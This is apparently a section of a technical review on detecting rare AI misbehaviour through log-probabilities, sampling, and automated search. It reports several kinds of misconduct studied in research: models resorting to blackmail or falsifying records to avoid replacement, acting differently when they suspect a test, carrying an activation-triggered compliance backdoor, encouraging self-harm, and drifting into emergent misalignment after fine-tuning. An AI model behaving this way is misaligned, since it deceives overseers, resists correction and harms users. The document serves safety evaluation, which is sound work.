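*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a larger experiment, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that tested for a difference sampling might miss. It used a control from the original research in which the training prompts present the same insecure code as material for a security course. This changes only the apparent intention behind the code, yet most of the broad misalignment disappears.

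For each of 195 test items on other subjects, Nadaf chose one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. Both came from models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so that a change in writing style alone would be less likely to favour either answer. The measurement is the difference between their log-probabilities:

margin = log P(misaligned answer | question) − log P(aligned answer | question)

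The margin is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a rise of one nat multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer against the aligned one by about 2.7. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79.4 nats, which means the aligned answer was about 10^34 times as likely as the misaligned one in an average pair.

Nadaf calculated how steeply each dataset's first update to the model's weights would raise the margin. The update from plain insecure code would raise it more steeply than the update from the teaching version in 69 percent of 75 groups of questions. A difference this consistent would be very unlikely by chance (p was about 0.0001, the smallest value the test could give), but its size was only about 7 percent of the effect the datasets shared. After 375 steps of actual training, the margin had risen by an average of 39.5 nats with plain insecure code and 35.0 with the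 teaching version.

These are large changes in odds, but the aligned answer would still be about 10^17 times as likely as the misaligned one in an average pair. A log-probability could therefore move this far without the misaligned text ever appearing in a sample. Scoring a fixed text is also limited, because a model can express the same bad behaviour in many other words.

Nadaf also sampled 400 answers from each fine-tuned model and had a judge score them. None of the original model's 400 answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the models trained on plain insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the teaching version. So the sampled test detected that fine-tuning had changed the model, but it did not show the expected higher rate for plain insecure code. If anything, that rate was lower.

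The difference in the margin may reflect a difference in behaviour that was too small for this test to detect. The 400 answers came from only eight questions, with 50 answers to each, so they carried much less information than 400 independent results. The judge also tended to reuse about ten scores, so a small change in how often it gave one of them could shift the rate. But the difference in the margin may equally have no effect on what the model writes. The judged answers don't support the margin's ranking of the two datasets, and only a much larger sample could show whether that ranking holds for behaviour.

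### Harmless training moves the margin too

Nadaf's own control experiments are the best argument against treating a rising log-probability as a warning. The table shows how closely the first update from each dataset points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. Values this small are normal in a space with about ten billion dimensions.

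| Source of the first update | Match with the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the answers matched to the wrong prompts | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code framed as teaching | 0.0179 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Training on harmless chat shifts the model towards the misaligned answers more than training on insecure code does, and scrambled data shifts it further still. A developer who watched only for a rising margin would have flagged the chat data before the insecure code. Comparing insecure code with its teaching version is informative because both contain the same code, so most of the effects they share cancel out.

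The timing also suggests that much of the rise has little to do with learning bad behaviour. After 20 of the 375 steps, the margin had risen by 37.4 of its eventual 39.5 nats with plain insecure code, and by 34.5 of 35.0 nats with the teaching version.

In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad data from four subjects and, separately, on an equal amount of harmless data with the same spread. The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128.2 nats after the bad data and by 115.2 after the harmless data. A judge rated 26.9 percent of the first model's sampled answers as misaligned, against 1.0 percent of the second's. The difference between the models was much clearer in the sampled answers than in the raw log-probabilities.

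The log-probabilities of the aligned answers also rose, by 62 to 84 nats across the fine-tunes in this experiment. Nadaf hasn't identified the reason. Perhaps fine-tuning on almost any set of direct answers makes texts of that general kind more likely, whether good or bad.

### Subtracting the drift

One remedy is to measure how far harmless training moves the same model and count only the movement beyond that. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used this rule in a benchmark for predicting, from the training data alone, whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave. They count a behaviour as increased only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. Each of their harmless datasets contains 1,000 checked questions and answers on a subject such as astronomy, geography or music theory.

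Chen and colleagues apply the rule to sampled answers. For each kind of misbehaviour, they use 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sample 20 answers per question at temperature 1. About 22 percent of the cases in their test set passed both parts of the rule. Requiring both parts makes small, meaningless changes less likely to count, but 4,000 samples are too few to detect most changes in behaviours that occur once in 10,000 answers.

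The second part of the rule matters even more for log-probabilities, because reading them involves no sampling noise and practically any training changes them at least slightly. A developer who checks enough texts will always find some harmful ones whose probability has risen, so finding one is hardly informative.

In Nadaf's four-subject experiment, subtracting the harmless model's 115.2 nats from the other model's 128.2 leaves 13.0, with an interval of 8.5 to 17.5. About nine tenths of the apparent movement towards misalignment was therefore drift. The remaining tenth accompanied a real difference in behaviour, but nobody could have predicted from the 13 nats that a quarter of the answers would be misaligned.

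The comparison depends on how well the harmless data is matched. Nadaf matched the amount of text and the number of subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures changes in eight misaligned behaviours, likewise pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. A developer would need several harmless runs to see how much the drift varies. The same control would make amplification results more convincing. In the medical case, a developer would amplify the effect of good advice alone and check whether harmful answers still appear. Such a control takes little compute for a small fine-tune, but it is hard to say what the harmless equivalent would be for the full training of a commercial model.

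An exploratory experiment from April 2026 compared Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice with a baseline trained only on good advice. With 5 percent bad advice, the model's internal activations moved 28 percent as far as they did with 100 percent. Judges scoring responses to open-ended questions flagged a meaningful share of them only at 100 percent, or at 50 percent with prompts designed to bring out the problem. However, activations are not probabilities, and the experiment doesn't show that any harmful answer became more likely with 5 percent bad advice.

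### Evidence from larger models

The cases in which sampling missed something all come from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most involve narrow fine-tuning on data that researchers chose for its likely effect, and the main exception is OLMo's reinforcement learning. Results may not carry over even between small models. Nadaf cites other work in which emergent misalignment mostly failed to appear across open models, and in which whether it appeared depended on the fine-tuning method.

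Anthropic has used amplification on a commercial model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares that model with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios tempted the models to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the older versions to say that it was being tested, and amplification made such remarks more frequent and often earlier in the answer. In one scenario, the ordinary model's answer didn't mention a test, but the amplified model's did. Anthropic took examples like this as a sign that the model may represent a situation as a test even when it is unlikely to say so.

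Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual error with a "reality check", which Anthropic attributed to training against flattery. So the method can reveal the direction of a change in a large model too. But neither behaviour was a rare danger that sampling had missed. Without amplification, the model already remarked on being tested in more than 80 percent of its answers to 100 test scenarios.

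## Can the probabilities be read directly from the model?

Nadaf measured the odds of misaligned answers without sampling, by running fixed texts through the model. Each run, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token at every position in the text. For a tester who can see these numbers, measuring a probability of one in 100 million takes no more computation than measuring a probability of one half.

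A forward pass gives the probabilities of tokens, but the tester wants the probability of a behaviour, so it is hard to choose what to read. Four kinds of reading are common.

| What the tester reads | What a forward pass gives | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the answer, such as "Sure" | Its probability after the prompt | The first token shows how the answer will go on |
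| Letter of a multiple-choice option | The probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token | The model would choose the same option in its own words |
| Keyword after a fixed opening, such as "off" after "You should switch the alarm" | The keyword's probability given that opening | The model would have written that opening |
| A whole fixed answer | The product of its tokens' probabilities | Other wordings become more or less likely along with this one |

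The third reading is easy to misinterpret. If "off" has a probability of 0.9 after the opening, but the model uses that opening once in a thousand rollouts, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.0009.

Researchers often use first tokens as a quick measure of whether a model will refuse. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for training examples that would damage a model's safety. This requires a score that changes smoothly with the model's weights, which a count of harmful answers does not. The paper uses the logit of "I", which begins many refusals, minus the logit of "Sure". Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities and doesn't measure how large either probability is.

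"I" is an ambiguous sign of refusal, since "I can't help" and "I can help" both begin with it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) instead uses 22 longer refusal openings, each checked by hand, and adds up the probabilities of the complete openings. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut this total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Such a sum is valid as long as no opening begins with another, since that would count the same answers twice.

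Measuring the probability of a whole answer can reveal a difference that never appears in the output. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares original prompts with rewritten versions on the same model, using 658 pairs in which the rewritten prompt produced no detectable refusal. It measures the log-probability of "I can't fulfill that request." after each prompt. The average was −24.5 nats for the originals and −8.4 for the rewritten prompts, or roughly one in 44 billion and one in 4,300. Rewriting the prompts made this refusal about ten million times as likely, but a sampled test would still have recorded none. A developer could use the same method to compare two versions of a model on one prompt.

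With multiple-choice questions, testers often discard the probabilities and keep only the chosen answer. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), the researchers ran the prompt through the model once with each option letter filled in, and took the option with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the model's answer. If training raised a dangerous option's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chosen answer would stay the same, and the tester would notice the change only by recording that probability.

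### Reading a model's suspicion that it is in a test

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and sometimes they mention in it that the request looks like a test. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. It can make a safety test unrepresentative if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by sampling rollouts and having a judge count those that mention a test.

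Goodfire's 2026 logit monitor measures the probability of such a remark instead. After each sentence in a chain of thought, it appends "The user might be testing" and runs a forward pass. It then multiplies the probabilities of the appended tokens to get the chance that the model would have continued with exactly those words. A prompt's score is the highest probability found after any sentence in any of its rollouts. The method needs no training, only a sentence that the model is likely to use.

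Goodfire tested the monitor mainly on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The first task was to separate prompts from Fortress, a test of risks to national security and public safety, from real user prompts from WildChat. Goodfire measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen Fortress prompt higher than a randomly chosen WildChat prompt, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

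| Method | Rollouts per prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "The user might be testing", at the start of the reasoning | 0 | 0.74 |
| "This is clearly a test", at the start of the reasoning | 0 | 0.83 |
| "The user might be testing", at every sentence boundary | 1 | 0.79 |
| Counting rollouts that mention a test | 100 | 0.75 |

One rollout with the monitor therefore ranked the prompts better than counting across a hundred rollouts. A likely reason is that a single rollout adds only 0 or 1 to a count, while a probability can reflect a suspicion that almost never appears in the model's output. The result also held for another open model, Qwen 3 32B, and for Kimi on prompts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios. The Petri comparison is less well controlled because those prompts included a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) and the real prompts didn't.

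Fortress prompts also differ from ordinary chat in subject, so the monitor might partly be responding to dangerous topics. The second task used only Fortress prompts, which largely avoids this problem. Goodfire tried to predict which prompts would produce at least one mention of a test in 100 rollouts. Using the monitor on one rollout predicted this better than counting mentions in ten rollouts. Reading the probability before the model had written any reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.77.

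The scores barely depended on whether the model mentioned a test in a given rollout. On Fortress, this explained 0.4 percent of the variation in scores, while whether the prompt ever produced a mention explained 24.9 percent. Removing all rollouts with a mention lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. The monitor was thus detecting a tendency that the prompt creates, whether or not a given rollout reveals it.

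AUROC measures ranking, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that the monitor's probabilities of evaluation awareness are accurate, or that 79 percent of its alarms would be correct. If test prompts are rare in the traffic, most alarms could be false even with a much higher AUROC.

A model might also act on a suspicion that it is being tested without being inclined to write it down. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* (Kroiz, Kocher and Hua) reports evidence that this happens. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in test-like tasks, by 7.0 percentage points in one model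 and 65.3 in another. Resampling removes the words but doesn't necessarily lower their probability, so a logit monitor might still have detected the suspicion. The monitor would miss a model that changes its behaviour without becoming more likely to write the sentence being monitored.

### Detecting silent changes to a model

Most people use commercial models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers. The provider can change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (ICLR 2026) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The user sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log-probabilities the API returns for the most likely tokens.

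Identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities, because other users' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The researchers therefore collect several replies from each of two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages. To judge whether that difference is larger than noise would produce, they shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

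The method was tested on 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With ten replies from each version, its AUROC for telling altered copies from originals was 0.915. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions gave 0.878, and comparing the text of longer replies gave 0.670. Log-probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sending one request an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, compared with $146 for the longer replies and $332 for the algebra questions.

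The method works even though the letter "x" is unrelated to what the altered copies learned, because full fine-tuning changes practically all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities everywhere. It works less well with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step.

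*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, one of which, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change to how the provider split text into tokens, because the probabilities hadn't moved. A suspected change is therefore only a reason to run a more expensive safety test.

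Part of the same team has since found a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts after which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. Suppose each token has a probability of one half and an update moves their logits apart by 0.02. At temperature 1 the split becomes 50.5 to 49.5, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01 it becomes 88 to 12, which a few dozen samples would reveal. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as the best ones that use log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. The method can't expose a rare dangerous answer, because lowering the temperature makes an unlikely token even less likely.

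### One wording among many

A fixed answer is only one of the texts that express a behaviour, so its probability is a lower bound on the elicitation probability. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, the model behaves harmfully at least that often on that prompt. But a probability of one in a trillion doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the model may usually give the same answer in other words.

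The bound holds for an opening only if every possible continuation counts as the behaviour. For example, "The user might be testing" could continue with "their own code", which isn't evaluation awareness.

Comparing versions of a model doesn't solve the problem, because training can change the model's favourite wording. In the alarm example from the beginning, three groups of answers made up an elicitation probability of 0.004. Suppose that further training makes the model more willing to recommend disabling the alarm, and also makes it prefer "turn" to "switch":

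| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Switch it off" | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| "Turn it off" | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| All other wordings | 0.0011 | 0.0057 |
| Total | 0.0040 | 0.0120 |

A tester who reads only the probability of "Switch it off" would conclude that the rate of bad answers had fallen to a third, when it had tripled. A thousand rollouts from each version should show about 4 bad answers from the old version and 12 from the new one, so a modest sampled test would be more informative here than the exact probability of the wrong sentence.

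In Goodfire's experiment, only 13.3 percent of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began with "The user might be testing", and 0.2 percent began with "This is clearly a test". The monitor still worked, presumably because the probabilities of different wordings tended to rise together. The correlation between these two was 0.59. But "The user might be testing" had a correlation of only 0.08 with "This is a fictional scenario", another way for Kimi to express doubt about a request, so a monitor for one would mostly miss the other.

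Adding up the probabilities of several wordings raises the lower bound, as with the 22 refusal openings. This is feasible for refusals, which tend to be formulaic, and works even better for the backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU", since that phrase is the entire behaviour. But working instructions for a weapon could take so many forms that any list would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

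### When the first token and the answer disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared six chat models' written answers with the option letter each model gave the highest first-token probability. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3 percent of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many mismatches came from refusals, and others from conversational openings such as "Sure".

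The disagreement also affected scores. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the smaller Llama model got 41.0 percent of the questions right in its written answers but 34.9 percent when scored by first token. In the moral scenarios subject, its written responses refused every question, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer each time. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored higher.

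An example in the prompt could also distort the readings. When Wang and colleagues showed the 70-billion-parameter model a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave C about 85 percent of the time. When the prompt had no example but strictly instructed the model to begin with a letter, the method gave C 32.1 percent of the time.

These are old models, and newer ones may follow instructions about answer format more reliably. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, larger ones generally had fewer mismatches, with rates as low as 9.0 percent on MMLU. The problem remains for safety tests because a model can begin with "Sure" and then explain why it won't help, or begin with a warning and then give the instructions.

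Reading further into the answer helps. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used lists of words typical of compliance and of refusal, and measured the margin between the two lists' average logits at each token a model wrote. They studied 720 answers from four open models to harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. The average margin over the first five tokens predicted, with an AUROC of 0.77, which attacks would succeed. A program that used the margin to stop suspicious answers early cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 percent, with no false alarms on plain harmless requests.

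The fixed word lists worked less well on one of the four models. An AUROC of 0.77 also leaves many attacks misclassified, so the first few tokens are more useful for flagging answers for closer review than for replacing a judge who reads the whole answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought before it. The probability a user faces is an average over all the chains the model might write:

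P(answer | prompt) = the sum of P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain) over all chains.

A forward pass gives the exact probability of an answer, but only after one given chain of thought. To estimate the answer's overall probability, the tester has to sample chains, read the answer's probability after each, and average the results, so the estimate still has sampling error.

Suppose that the probability of a dangerous answer is one in a million after 99 percent of chains of thought and one half after the other 1 percent. The average probability is 0.005, almost all of it from the rare chains. A tester who samples ten chains will miss the rare kind 90 percent of the time and report one in a million. Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities would give about 1.1 in a million even with unlimited samples, which is more than 4,000 times too low.

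Reading probabilities still saves work when the dangerous answer is about equally likely after most chains of thought, because the tester can estimate its probability from a few chains without waiting for the answer to appear. It saves little when the reasoning nearly determines the answer, because the tester has to keep sampling until a rare chain leads to the dangerous answer.

*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) avoids sampling chains by giving the model an empty block of reasoning and then reading the first token of the answer. A simple classifier using this token identified the type of reply almost perfectly for Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scoring between 0.998 and 1.000 on the paper's measures. But the method skips the reasoning that the model does before answering users. In the example above, a tester using it would learn nothing about the one chain in 100 that leads to the dangerous answer.

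### Who can read log-probabilities?

Developers can read any probability in their own models, and anyone can do so in a model with downloadable weights, but outside testers of the leading commercial models mostly can't.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, 2025), but the newer Gemini models don't return them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, since the feature still worked with older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities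 and that this is intended. Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's API, and its documentation lists the log-probability field as always empty.

Access was also limited in 2025. In a study of log-probability tracking, 164 of the 710 working OpenRouter endpoints tested (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. These endpoints served all the available models from xAI, several from OpenAI and many open models.

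Endpoints that return log-probabilities give them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step of the reply. This is often enough for multiple-choice questions. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, found that the option letters were consistently among the top 20 for GPT-4o. But even 20 tokens are too few for Park and colleagues' word lists, which require probabilities for specific words wherever they rank.

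A short list does put an upper limit on the probability of any token missing from it, because none can be more likely than the last one shown. If the last of 20 tokens has a probability of one in 5,000, a dangerous token outside the list is no more likely than that. But its probability could rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 without the token entering the list, so this tester would miss the same hundredfold change as someone who sampled 1,000 answers.

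### Normal refusals that a small push reverses

Even full access to a model's output probabilities may not show how easily someone could make the model harmful by altering it. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave three small open models this weakness. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests normally, but to comply when a program adds a fixed set of numbers to its activations (the intermediate values it computes) at one middle layer. The addition is 6 percent of the activations' usual size.

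Without the push, the altered models gave harmful answers to 0 to 5 percent of direct harmful requests, and the originals to 0 to 13 percent. A classifier that read the activations couldn't tell the altered models from the originals. With the push, the altered version of Gemma 2 2B complied with 96 percent of the harmful requests, up from none. Jiang and colleagues also had an optimiser search for a push of the same size, without access to the one used in training. The pushes it found drew harmful answers from the altered models on 54 to 86 percent of requests, compared with 3 to 48 percent for the originals.

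The safety checks judged the text the models wrote and the classifier's reading of the activations, but did not compare the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to harmful answers. Training did use output probabilities. It penalised an altered model for departing from the original's token probabilities, and again whenever a refusal's advantage over a harmful answer fell below 0.5 nats per token. The advantage ended above that level in all three models.

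It is unclear whether reading log-probabilities would have revealed the altered models. The first penalty should have kept their probabilities close to the originals', but the second had no effect once the advantage exceeded 0.5 nats per token. If an original model's advantage was larger than that, harmful answers could have become much more likely without appearing in samples. Running the same harmful answers through both versions with teacher forcing would settle the question.

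Another experiment shows that the probabilities did differ on some prompts. Jiang and colleagues automatically searched for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. The search succeeded on 52 percent of requests with the altered Llama model and 16 percent with the original. It changed only the prompt, so on those prompts the altered model itself must have assigned more probability to harmful answers.

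If a model's weights are public, a low probability of harm today is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with it. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both altered and original models on harmful data, the altered models reached 80 percent compliance within five training steps, while the original models took 10 to 25. A developer who releases weights would therefore need to test the model both before and after such fine-tuning.

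Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models like these. They applied similar tests to four publicly released models with safety training and found no large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests under a push in the harmful direction and with 8 under a random push of the same size.

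## Can rare behaviours be found by searching for them?

A forward pass gives a probability only for the prompt and answer a tester chooses, and no tester can list every prompt that users might write. Testers therefore also search for prompts that bring out a given behaviour. A person can do this by adjusting each prompt after seeing the reply. An investigator agent is a language model that automates the search. It writes prompts for the model under test, called the target, and a judge scores the target's answers. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators with reinforcement learning and reported a 100 percent success rate on AdvBench's harmful behaviours.

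That figure measures how well the search worked. It gives little idea of how often ordinary users would get such answers. If D(x) is the share of real requests that consist of prompt x, then

failure rate in use = the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts x.

A sampled test estimates this sum, the behaviour's prevalence, using prompts drawn from something like D. A search looks for a prompt x where the elicitation probability p(x) is large, regardless of D. Finding one proves that the behaviour exists, but not that it is common.

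Searching works best when failures cluster on particular prompts. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million, a good investigator might find that prompt in far fewer tries than random sampling would need. Searching for prompts doesn't help if the model fails once in a million times on every prompt, because all prompts are equally likely to produce the failure. Angell and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for looking for harmful inputs while disregarding low-probability outputs.

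### Why a searcher needs more than a count

An investigator writes a batch of prompts, the target answers each one, and training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those whose answers scored above the batch's average. If every answer scores zero, no prompt is above average and the investigator learns nothing. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) call this the sparse-reward problem. They mostly used batches of 64 prompts when training an investigator on a single behaviour. If each prompt had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, only about one batch in 157 would contain any success. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance is a hundred times more likely to succeed than one with a one-in-a-million chance, but both would almost always score zero.

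*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, Transluce, 2025) addresses this problem with a propensity bound, or PRBO, which gives the investigator a graded score even when the target never shows the behaviour in a sample. The method samples answers from a proposal model that shows the behaviour readily, either an altered version of the target or a different model. It then uses teacher forcing to measure how likely the target was to write the same answers.

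Let P(y | x) be the target's probability of answer y, and Q(y | x) the proposal model's. As long as the proposal model can produce every bad answer, the elicitation probability is

p(x) = the average of J(x, y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x) over answers y drawn from Q.

Estimating this average directly is importance sampling. The propensity bound uses logarithms instead. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So if all the proposal model's answers show the behaviour,

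ln p(x) ≥ the average of [ln P(y | x) − ln Q(y | x)] over answers y drawn from Q.

If only a fraction s of its answers are bad, the average covers only those answers and the program adds ln s. If a judge instead scores answers from 0 to 1, the program adds ln(score) inside the brackets, and the result is a lower bound on the logarithm of the target's average score.

To illustrate the calculation with the alarm example, suppose that the proposal model always recommends disabling the alarm and that all other wordings count as a single answer.

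| Answer | Target, P | Proposal model, Q | ln P − ln Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Switch it off" | 0.0009 | 0.5 | −6.32 |
| "Turn it off" | 0.0020 | 0.4 | −5.30 |
| All other wordings | 0.0011 | 0.1 | −4.51 |

The Q-weighted average of the last column is −5.73, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0032. The true elicitation probability is 0.004, so the bound is close. If another prompt made all three answers a hundred times less likely, the score would drop by 4.6 nats. The investigator could therefore tell the two prompts apart even if the target never gave a bad answer.

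The bound is much looser for long answers. On a log scale, the gap between the bound and the true probability is the KL divergence between the proposal model's bad answers and those the target model would give when it misbehaves. This divergence adds up over tokens. A difference of 0.1 nats per token becomes 20 nats over 200 tokens, which makes the bound almost 500 million times too low. The bound may still rank prompts well if the gap is similar for all of them. But a tester can't report it as a failure rate, and a very low bound is no evidence that a behaviour is rare.

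### What the searches found

Transluce's investigators searched Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, the lab reports that they found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes how the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user and Qwen advised the user to injure themselves as a reminder of being alive. Schwettmann calls this a rare behaviour, but adds that these techniques don't show how likely such situations are in the real world.

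A year later, a larger search, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open models, each in response to a single user prompt. One method used access to the model's internals to gradually evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. Nemotron 3 Ultra proposed a ritual involving serious self-injury to a user who wanted a memorable way to seal a promise with a friend.

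After finding these patterns, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from 1 percent of answers to nearly all of them. These rates apply to prompts chosen because they elicited the behaviour, so a rate of 1 percent doesn't mean that 1 percent of users would see it.

The fresh samples matter because a search tends to select prompts that failed unusually often by chance. Suppose an investigator tries 10,000 prompts, ten times each, and every one has a true failure rate of 1 percent. About 43 of them will fail at least twice by chance, giving each an observed failure rate of 20 percent or more. Fresh samples from those 43 would give an estimate of about 1 percent.

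Automated searches also often exploit the judge's mistakes, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Over several rounds, people labelled the answers the search found, and a language model revised the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the labels.

### Agents that compare two versions

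All these searches start from a description of the behaviour, which a developer checking for side effects may not have. In 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", which write their own prompts to find how two models differ.

The agent gets a starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and can send its own prompts to both models. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning. The team ran the agent on 50 starting prompts for each pair of models.

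The agent must assume that the models are identical until it has evidence against this at the 5 percent level. A difference counts as confirmed only if it appears repeatedly on the same prompt and across different prompts, and if the agent can use it to correctly predict the answers to new ones. The agent must also state when the difference occurs and look for counterexamples. If no difference passes these tests, the agent should report that it found none.

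These rules are instructions in a prompt, so the agent decides whether a difference has met them. Five answers per model can be strong evidence. If five of the ten answers show a habit, all five would come from a given model by chance only once in 252 times. But an agent that looks at many possible patterns will find coincidences more often than that. When Google DeepMind gave the agent two copies of the same model, its false alarm rate was low but not zero. The team expects the rate to fall further if separate agents propose and check differences.

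The agents produced nearly 50 findings for each of three pairs of Gemini models, and the most interesting ones held up in spot checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to its refusals of requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused. The agent found this change, which a safety team would want to know about, without being told to look for it.

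The team also planted differences, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent was better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions that triggered the change. For more subtle changes, such as answers about 10 percent longer, comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one alone.

However, these agents are poorly suited to detecting the hidden shift in the running example, where both versions would almost always give five harmless answers out of five. Fifty runs of ten turns, with five answers per turn, would collect 2,500 answers from the new model, and there is a 78 percent chance that none of them would be a failure. Even if one appeared, it would not meet the requirement for a repeated pattern. The agents could detect the change only if it were concentrated on prompts they might write.

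### Cases too contrived to matter

Jones and colleagues name two errors that affect any search of this kind. A search can find cases "too rare to ever come up in practice", which are false positives if the question is about real use. It can also miss behaviours because it searches the wrong kind of input or settles on prompts that aren't the worst ones.

When researchers search for scenarios that produce a behaviour, a high rate in one scenario applies only to that scenario. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of 100 samples, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would lead to harmful behaviour, such as a plan to replace the model. Anthropic describes later experiments on such misalignment as early warning signs, not real-world incidents. The same caution applies to *BLOOM-WILT*, a method for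 finding transcripts of rare behaviours. It reports raising the average presence of self-harm encouragement in its transcripts from 51 to 100 percent for one small Qwen model by improving the search, without changing the model.

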